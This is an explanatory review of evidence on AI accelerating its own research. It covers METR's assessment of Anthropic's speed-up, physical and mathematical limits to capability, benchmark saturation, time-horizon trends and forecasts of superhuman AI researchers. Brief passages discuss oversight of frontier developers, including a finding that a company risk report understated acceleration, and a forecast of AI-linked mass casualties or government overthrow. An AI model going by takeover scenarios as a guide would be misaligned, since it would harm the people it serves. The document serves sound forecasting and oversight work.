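In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, around when the experiment measured a slowdown. The comparison is loose because the survey and the experiment covered different people doing different work, but it gives some reason to suspect that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

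A twelvefold speed-up at Anthropic is therefore possible but poorly supported. The rise in staff estimates is more informative than the estimates themselves. If staff exaggerate by about the same factor each time, a doubled estimate still means that AI has become about twice as helpful. This would not hold if staff exaggerated more the second time because they were excited about the newer model.

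### Merged code, research led by AI and a research intern

Companies can count what their AI systems produce instead of relying on staff impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this implies individual researchers work more than twice as fast. For example, if code accounts for a third of research and the elasticity of substitution between code and other inputs is 1, eight times as much code doubles research output.

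Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase is fourfold and the speed-up in the example falls to 1.6. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His argument is still more persuasive than a poll, because the amount of code does not depend on how people feel.

Anthropic has also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. Claude led less than 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a weakness. The index also doesn't measure speed. If that 26 per cent of the work took no human time and nothing else changed, researchers would get about 1.35 times as much done. A much larger acceleration would require AI to help substantially with the rest,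 as Anthropic's researchers say it does.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work, and they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. This is consistent with what METR heard at Anthropic. AI saves a lot of work on tasks that someone else has defined. OpenAI does not expect a fully automated researcher until March 2028.

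### Can agents produce good research on their own?

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested the part of research that is hardest to measure. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so they could not have seen the answers during training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged the agents' two papers and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result.

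Two papers are a very small sample, and the models were weaker than those Anthropic had in October. The authors had spent a long time on their own answers, so they may have been demanding judges. But unlike AECI, the study tests whether an agent can turn an open question into a finding that experts accept. The negative result is evidence against claims that AI could already replace researchers. It does not contradict METR's estimate of a doubled pace, which depends on people using AI as an assistant. If anything, the agents' success with the engineering supports that estimate.

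If AI has made research much faster, there should be more discoveries. In a note from August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for an increase in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. This approach avoids self-reports and benchmarks, but companies publish few of their best algorithms, so public records could completely miss an acceleration inside Anthropic. Discoveries in mathematics could also multiply without making AI research any faster. Public counts are therefore better evidence of AI's effect on science in general than of whether AI speeds up its own development.

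### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, a company crosses it when overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more compute or other inputs. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might soon meet the threshold, but Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

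She may be right, but METR and the policy use slightly different baselines. METR measured progress against the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If growth was faster in an earlier period, doubling the average rate would not be enough to meet the policy's threshold. The confidence interval also starts at 1.5, so the data don't clearly show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

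METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from February 2026 and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with poorly chosen questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because other evidence showed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields.

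By the summer, METR was less comfortable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A company's published account can therefore lag behind its own data, which is a problem for anyone who uses such reports to decide when to act. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised an analysis by Anthropic that would cover its position on the threshold.

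### What one company's year can show about the loop

A doubled pace does not show whether the loop can sustain itself. If Anthropic's rate of progress jumped from 1 to 2 in October 2025 and stayed there, the company made two years' worth of progress over the year, and the acceleration is over. If the rate instead climbed steadily from 1 to 3, the total is the same, but the company is now moving three times as fast as before and still speeding up. METR saw some evidence that certain growth rates had risen further in recent months, which points towards continued acceleration, but the public chart has too few models to settle the question.

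A loop too weak to sustain itself could also have doubled the pace. At the estimated 9 per cent per ECI point, each point leads directly to another 0.56, so feedback eventually turns every point that people and new chips contribute into about 2.3. As long as they keep contributing at the same rate, progress runs at about 2.3 times the speed it would have without feedback, but does not accelerate further. METR's result is close to what this estimate implies.

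This does not show that the loop is below the threshold, since a loop above the threshold could also pass through a doubling before growth became much faster. Cotra's most dramatic extrapolation, to superintelligence within a year, assumes that the acceleration compounds, and the data cannot yet show whether it does.

A proper test of whether the loop is self-sustaining would measure progress while outside inputs stayed constant. Anthropic's staff and compute both grew during the year, so the test would require an estimate of how much progress they would have brought without AI. METR saw data on both, but readers cannot make this estimate from the redacted analysis. The next best test is to see what happens when hiring and chip purchases slow down. Growth should keep speeding up if the loop is self-sustaining, and otherwise settle at a new pace or fall back.

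The doubling matters for a race in either case. If Anthropic keeps up twice its old pace while a rival of equal capability stays at the old one, after twelve months Anthropic will be ahead by a year of the rival's progress. The lower estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers, does not show whether such a gap exists. Nobody has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google, so it is not clear whether Anthropic is gaining a lead or all developers are speeding up.

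On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, in METR's tests of public models, the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. As models approach the top score on a benchmark, their measured progress slows even if their real progress does not. If AECI levels off during 2027, the loop may have weakened, or the tests may only have become too easy.

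## Whether capability has a ceiling

A third reason the scores of Anthropic's models might level off is that capability itself might reach a ceiling. The ceiling could come from the physics of computers, from mathematics, from the tasks that AI does, or only from the way people measure intelligence. These limits are at very different distances from current systems, and some would not stop a competitor at all.

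### How much computing physics allows

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer has to use energy to erase information. An AND gate, a basic component of chips, erases information because it outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that this produces heat because the laws of physics preserve information. An erased bit has to go somewhere, and if it does not go to another part of the memory, it ends up in the random motion of molecules. The minimum energy per erased bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature.

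In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that one operation on two 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so it needs at least 2.9 × 10^−20 joules. By their figures, chips in early 2025 used about 10^−13 joules per operation, roughly 3.5 million times the minimum. A chip four times as efficient would still use almost a million times the minimum.

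Conventional chips will probably never get close to Landauer's limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how efficient these chips could become. Storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy, multiplying even two 4-bit numbers means switching about 30 transistors, and the chip also has to charge the wires between them. Their central estimate leaves room for a 200-fold improvement on Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, though the true figure could easily be five times higher or lower. The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, so at that pace manufacturers would use up a 200-fold improvement around 2044. If a company kept using the same amount of electricity for training, the improvement would be worth about 35 points on the ECI by the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues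 use, or about twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

Companies would first notice this limit in the price of computing. According to Ho and colleagues, an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years. If chips became free but no more efficient, computing would get only 11 times cheaper. With the 200-fold efficiency improvement as well, it would get about 2,300 times cheaper. After that, its price could fall only if electricity got cheaper.

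Landauer's minimum applies only to computers that erase information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, whose outputs always determine their inputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing as the only way around the limit. Nobody has built a practical reversible computer for training AI, and Ho and colleagues left reversible computing out of their estimate because it would require a substantial redesign of the hardware.

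Other bounds apply to reversible computers too, because they limit speed. The mathematician Hans Bremermann argued from quantum mechanics that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle. Lloyd used a later theorem, which limits how often a system with a given energy can change from one distinguishable state to another, and got 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, about four times Bremermann's figure. To reach that speed, a computer would have to use all the energy in its mass. Dividing the energy among more processors does not raise the total, because each processor runs more slowly. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives a bound a thousand times stricter for parallel computation and a billion times stricter for serial computation. An H100 does about 10^15 operations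 per second, roughly 26 orders of magnitude below even the strictest of these bounds.

In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and colleagues estimated the total room for improvement before effective physical limits. They measure it in effective compute, which is the amount of computing adjusted for software quality.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room |
|---|---|
| Better software | 10^13 times |
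| More efficient chips, current technology | about 200 times |
| More efficient chips, up to Landauer's limit | about 10^6 times |
| More chips, using solar energy on Earth | 10^5 times |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | a further 10^9 times |

The software estimate is the least certain. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, and Davidson and colleagues expected GPT-6 to need about 10^29, which suggests a gap of 10^5. They multiply this gap by a further factor of between 10^4 and 10^12, reasoning that people learn from poor data and that evolution is unlikely to have found the best algorithms. The middle of the resulting range is 10^13. The estimate treats an operation in a neural network as equivalent to one in a brain, and the further factor alone spans eight orders of magnitude. It gives some reason to think the limit is far away, but it is too uncertain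 to support any particular distance.

### Problems that more computing barely helps with

Some problems have no general solution, however powerful the computer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

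Turing's result sets no ceiling on capability. It rules out a method that can tell whether any given program stops, but people can prove that many particular programs stop, and a better AI could prove it for more of them. Any correct checker that leaves some programs undecided can be improved, if only by adding the answer for one more program. A competitor could therefore always get further than its rivals, though none could decide every program.

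Exponential growth in the number of possibilities is a more practical obstacle. If a planner has two options at every step, looking n steps ahead means examining 2^n possibilities. Since 2^10 is 1,024, a thousandfold increase in computing adds only about ten steps. Chess positions have around 35 legal moves, so the same increase adds barely one move by each player. Physical limits put something close to a ceiling on this kind of planning. Chips running at Landauer's limit, powered by all the sunlight that reaches Earth, would provide about 10^11 times as much computing, which would let the two-option planner look only 37 steps further ahead. Using the Sun's whole output would add another 30.

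*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists computational complexity among Toby Walsh's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. Complexity is a good reason to doubt that brute force will achieve much, but intelligence might still achieve a lot by finding better methods. Often only the hardest cases or the most obvious method require exponential computation. The number of possible routes through a set of cities grows extremely fast as cities are added, yet programs have found the shortest route through tens of thousands of points. In chess, a program can skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice, which in the best case doubles how far ahead it can look. Achieving the same result with hardware alone would require squaring the amount of computation.

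### Tasks with nothing left to win

In other cases the task itself limits performance. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives the example of noughts and crosses. A careful child can learn a strategy that never loses, and a superintelligence playing against that child could do no better than draw. Chess can also be played optimally by following every line of play to the end of the game, but no feasible computer could do this. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Chess and Go players can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

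Weather forecasting differs in that the limit is missing information. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, which takes about twenty days. Measurements twice as accurate would add two days, but once a forecaster makes the best possible use of the measurements, more intelligence adds nothing. The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the smallest disturbances grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. The usual estimate of the limit is around two weeks.

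In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord adds that even an optimal reasoner might be unable to predict the behaviour of other agents. That would matter a great deal in business or war, where a rival may try to be unpredictable. But prediction is rarely the only way to reach a goal; for example, a system that cannot forecast rain three weeks ahead can still design a better reservoir.

### A measure with a maximum built in

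Whether intelligence in general has a ceiling depends partly on how people define it. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments into a number. An environment here is any computable task that gives an agent rewards. The intelligence Υ of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore count for more. One with a three-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024.

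No agent can score above 1 because this definition caps both the total reward in any environment and the sum of the weights at 1. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) explains that the limit on rewards allows a meaningful comparison of agents over a potentially infinite number of steps. The ceiling is thus a by-product of a choice made for mathematical convenience. An agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it, so real systems could only approach that score.

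The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to base intelligence on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, that justifies the weights. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of less than 10^−30, so an agent could master it and hardly change its score. A system might therefore score close to the maximum and still have a lot to learn about any particular complicated task that people would pay for.

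Hutter shows that whether intelligence has a ceiling can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily towards a maximum of 1. On another scale, 1/(1 − I), a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 becomes a rise from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as I approaches 1, even though the program and its moves are the same. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because the step from 0.99 to 0.999 seems tiny.

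The second scale is better for some purposes. If I is the share of steps that an AI gets right, 1/(1 − I) is the average number of steps per failure. Ord uses a similar measure, the average time between failures, to show that a score can go to infinity just because a system becomes perfectly reliable. METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way, and an infinite horizon would mean only that a model never failed at the kinds of task in the test. If every step has to be right and errors are independent, the last fraction of a per cent of accuracy can still be valuable to someone with long jobs, as the table shows.

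| Steps done correctly | Average steps per failure | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 100,000 | 99% |

Improving from 99 to 99.9 per cent turns an AI that almost never finishes the job into one that finishes more than a third of the time. But the gains run out for jobs of this length, and the next improvement after the last row would add less than one percentage point. A customer would then benefit from a better AI only on longer or harder jobs.

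### What a ceiling would mean for a race

A ceiling far above current systems gives nobody a reason to stop soon, but developers might still reach it quickly. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, they will take 27 years to achieve the 10^13-fold gain that Davidson and colleagues think is possible in software. If AI made progress ten times as fast, they would take less than three. A stronger feedback loop would bring a race to any limit that exists sooner.

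Growth could also level off well below any fundamental limit. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, and suggests that growth might stall even earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started it. He also points out that growth continues forever in the standard economic models only because of their simple formula for diminishing returns, so they are not evidence that real growth would.

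Rivals would be unlikely to stop if neural networks reached a limit, since whoever found a better approach could get far ahead of the others. The search might take decades, however, and capability would plateau in the meantime. A ceiling on one task matters even less, because developers can move on to other tasks, as they do when a benchmark is saturated.

If capability as a whole reached a ceiling, companies could still compete on cost, speed and information. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating under a hard ceiling on capability, which would make the same capability cheaper and cheaper. Hutter argues that beyond such a bound, agents could differ only in their speed and in the information available to them. Both would still be worth paying for. A trading firm, for example, can profit by reaching the same conclusion as its rivals a second earlier.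 The race for capability itself would be over, but spending might not fall much.

A small lead could also matter more near a ceiling. Hutter suggests that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny advantage could decide which survive or hold power, as a split second decides a sprint. He calls the analogy "admittedly weak", and it fits most product markets badly.

### Chollet's argument that the environment is the bottleneck

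The AI researcher François Chollet thinks people would gain little from greater intelligence alone, even far below any physical limit. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the summary of Chollet's essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which says that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". Chollet argues that most of what makes people capable is outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence.

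Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that real problems are not a random sample of possible ones. After a thousand heads in a row, most people would conclude that a coin was biased, but someone who considered every sequence of tosses equally likely would still expect heads and tails with equal probability. Yudkowsky's answer seems decisive, because if the theorem ruled out better general problem-solvers, it would also rule out people being better than octopuses at a wide range of problems.

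On culture, Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human Go players after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. The example shows that an AI can sometimes do without accumulated human knowledge. But in Go, as in chess, a program can generate its own experience. A company developing drugs can't replace patients this way, and if a trial has to follow them for five years, having an AI design it won't make it shorter.

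Hutter's discussion of speed supports Chollet here. If an agent thinks faster while its surroundings stay the same, it can think more about each observation, but it doesn't receive observations any faster. At some point it may have drawn every useful conclusion from what it knows. Better reasoning could postpone that point by helping the agent choose more informative experiments, but the agent would still need to run them.

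Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" in a later post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. On one reading, the ratio is between skill and the experience needed to acquire it. If nobody could learn a task from fewer than ten examples, a system that needs a thousand has plenty of room to improve and one that needs twelve has almost none. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but considers the rest of the post mostly wrong.

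Even if Chollet is right about the ratio, capability can keep growing, because a system that learns as efficiently as possible will still learn more from more experience. Competitors would then have reason to build laboratories, robots and sensors, and to win customers whose work their AI could learn from. These all cost money and many take years to produce results, so Chollet's argument makes an economic stopping point more likely. It would imply a technical one only if there were also nothing left worth learning.

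## Plateau or continued growth: what trends and forecasts can show

A quantity that grows towards a ceiling often follows a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. Its growth rate is r(1 − x/K), where x is the present level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when x is close to zero. At a tenth of the ceiling the rate is 0.9r, only 10 per cent below the constant rate r of exponential growth.

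The table compares the two curves for a quantity that initially doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizon. The logistic curve's level and growth rate fall below the exponential's by the same percentage, so one column shows both.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate and level, compared with the exponential | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 14 months before reaching a tenth |
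| 10% | 90% | |
| 50% | 50% | 13 months after reaching a tenth |
| 90% | 10% | 25 months after reaching a tenth |

Detecting the slowdown at a tenth of the ceiling would require measurements accurate to within 10 per cent. AI measurements are much less accurate than that. In a March note on the errors in its time horizons, METR (2026) wrote that the confidence interval is often a factor of 2 in both directions. A logistic curve falls a factor of 2 behind exponential growth only when it reaches half its ceiling, at which point it can no longer double.

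Measuring many models reduces random error, but early data still contain almost no information about where the ceiling is. Today, a curve that will level off at 100 times the present level differs by about 1 per cent from one that will level off at 10,000 times that level.

Growth can also continue after one S-curve levels off. Suppose researchers find a new approach every year, and each follows the same curve as the last, a year later and with a ceiling ten times as high. Every approach levels off, yet the total grows about tenfold a year for as long as new approaches keep coming. Something like this may have happened in 2024, with AI progress speeding up even as gains from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, levelled off. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recalls in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*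 that people were then saying pre-training was hitting a wall. Epoch AI now dates the start of a faster trend to early that year. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good answers.

### Scores that cannot pass 100

A percentage score cannot rise above 100, even if the ability it measures can keep improving. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

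A chart of this score will be almost flat from now on, even if models keep getting better at mathematics, because the score is close to the test's maximum. An improvement that doubles a model's odds of solving a problem would add 17 percentage points to a score of 50 per cent, but only 1.2 points to a score of 97.6 per cent. A flat curve would therefore not be evidence that ability has plateaued.

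The opposite mistake is to treat a near-perfect score as mastery. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports two scores from the same day. Astra got 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the puzzles, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. OpenAI announced that Astra saturates the test, while the foundation said it was not calling Astra a general intelligence. Whether the puzzles are "solved" depends on which software counts, and neither score is evidence about work very unlike the puzzles.

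Developers replace a saturated test with a harder one, but scores on the two are not comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves no continuous series of scores for plotting a long-term trend. Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability* (2026), arguing that claims of AI "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" both need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature. No such scale exists for AI. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

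Lewis is right that no scale measures capability itself, but growth on a particular scale can still matter. If AI completes week-long tasks this year and month-long tasks next year, a company can plan around that without knowing whether next year's gain in capability was bigger than this year's.

### Time horizons and their limits

METR's time horizon has no built-in maximum. Second Thoughts explains how the original study put models as different as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one chart. METR combined three sets of tasks, from software steps of a few seconds to research problems of about eight hours, and measured their difficulty by the time a human expert needs. GPT-2 completed half of the tasks that take a person about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of those that take about 50 minutes. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it fits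 a curve for each model to predict success from task length, then finds where that curve crosses 50 per cent.

In January 2026 METR (2026) published revised estimates based on a new set of tasks. The estimates were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, compared with about seven months on METR's original estimate. Part of the difference came from the new tasks, which lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, making the trend steeper. Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly around four months.

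By spring 2026 METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models well. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and "at least 16" for Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it could not measure anything above 16 hours reliably. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. The longest task took a person 30 hours, according to Todd, who estimated from other scores that Mythos should have a horizon of around 40 hours. Even for Opus 4.5, METR's first confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty, because the suite had too few long tasks to rule out high values.

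METR's March note lists other weak points in the estimates. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raises their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent.

The doubling time is much less sensitive to measurement error than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, treating the time people need for each task as uncertain. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, because multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time. The doubling time would be affected if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. The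 recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the data available.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which could explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 but not the fast growth since then.

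Forecasters also disagree about how time horizons will grow. Todd reports a common view that they should eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader objected that a junior software developer who handles multi-week tasks well is still a long way from being able to guide a million-line project for years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) called this disagreement a huge weakness of their own forecasting method, because it leads to vastly different predictions from the same data.

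Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's time horizon chart in November with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did much worse on tasks where no program can check the answer. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on checkable tasks therefore showed no sign of a plateau, but it had not fully carried over to the kind of work that would let AI direct its own research.

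### Real tasks inside AI companies

Ramez Naam thinks the benchmark trend is badly misleading about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses company data to estimate the length of the longest tasks AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after allowing for vague instructions and broken tools. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's tasks are 41 and 33 times as long.

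A 33-fold gap matters less than it seems to if it stays constant. It is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

But OpenAI's data also show rapid growth. OpenAI reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A 46 per cent success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50 per cent horizon of very roughly two hours, but the 80 per cent horizon is still about a quarter of an hour. The success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so agents can improve a lot at long tasks while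 still failing too many short ones to have a longer 80 per cent horizon.

According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that researchers may also have given agents different work as the models improved. If they handed over harder tasks, the success rates understate the improvement. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence of the length of tasks a company can hand over today than of how fast AI is improving.

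### The public index and the unreleased models

The ECI is better for tracking long trends than a single benchmark is because it combines many tests of different difficulty. Epoch AI estimated that the best public score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. It has since risen by about 14 points a year, with no clear further acceleration. According to the Russian report, progress on OpenAI's internal version of the index has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17 per cent faster than Epoch's public trend, a much smaller difference than the near-doubling METR found at Anthropic.

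Anthropic's scores have been rising by about 29 points a year on its own version of the index, according to dprkay. Anthropic's and Epoch's versions use different tests, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's has more coding and multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's.

The reading also depends on which models go on the chart. Mythos represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, though outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's. Todd considered four explanations:

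- Mythos was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind.
- Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training compute, which it could not repeat.
- Models were learning general skills for long tasks, so progress on such tasks would keep accelerating.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster.

Todd thought the first two explanations most plausible. But the unreleased models in METR's assessment suggest that progress did not return to its old pace after Mythos, as it should have if those two were sufficient. Estimates of the acceleration have also risen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic had reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 times only six weeks before METR estimated 1.9.

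Choosing between Todd's last two explanations is harder, because models that get better at long tasks would raise the index even if nobody at Anthropic worked faster. Comparisons between companies are also unfair unless they include all unreleased models. dprkay found that two of Anthropic's unreleased models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, a lead of about three weeks at the current pace. That lead is small for a single comparison, but other companies have unreleased models too.

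### Forecasts made after METR's assessment

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the most detailed forecast since METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. All of them think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

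They use several methods. "Research taste" in the table means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| What Lifland and colleagues extrapolate | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| How much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up of software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
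| Their full model, using only runs in which AI now speeds up progress 1.7-fold | February 2027 |

The February date moves later if the model must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods depend heavily on the same data, which cover about a year at Anthropic and are largely based on staff impressions or on ratings by Anthropic's models. If those data are misleading, most of the methods will be wrong in the same direction. Most of them also continue a recent trend, which cannot reveal a logistic curve that is still far from its ceiling.

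Other people who revised their forecasts in November were less confident about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. This forecast of harm depends on how people and AI systems behave as well as on capability. Mother Jones calls it an outlier and reports that most people who worry about such risks expect them to be a few years away.

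### Earlier and slower forecasts

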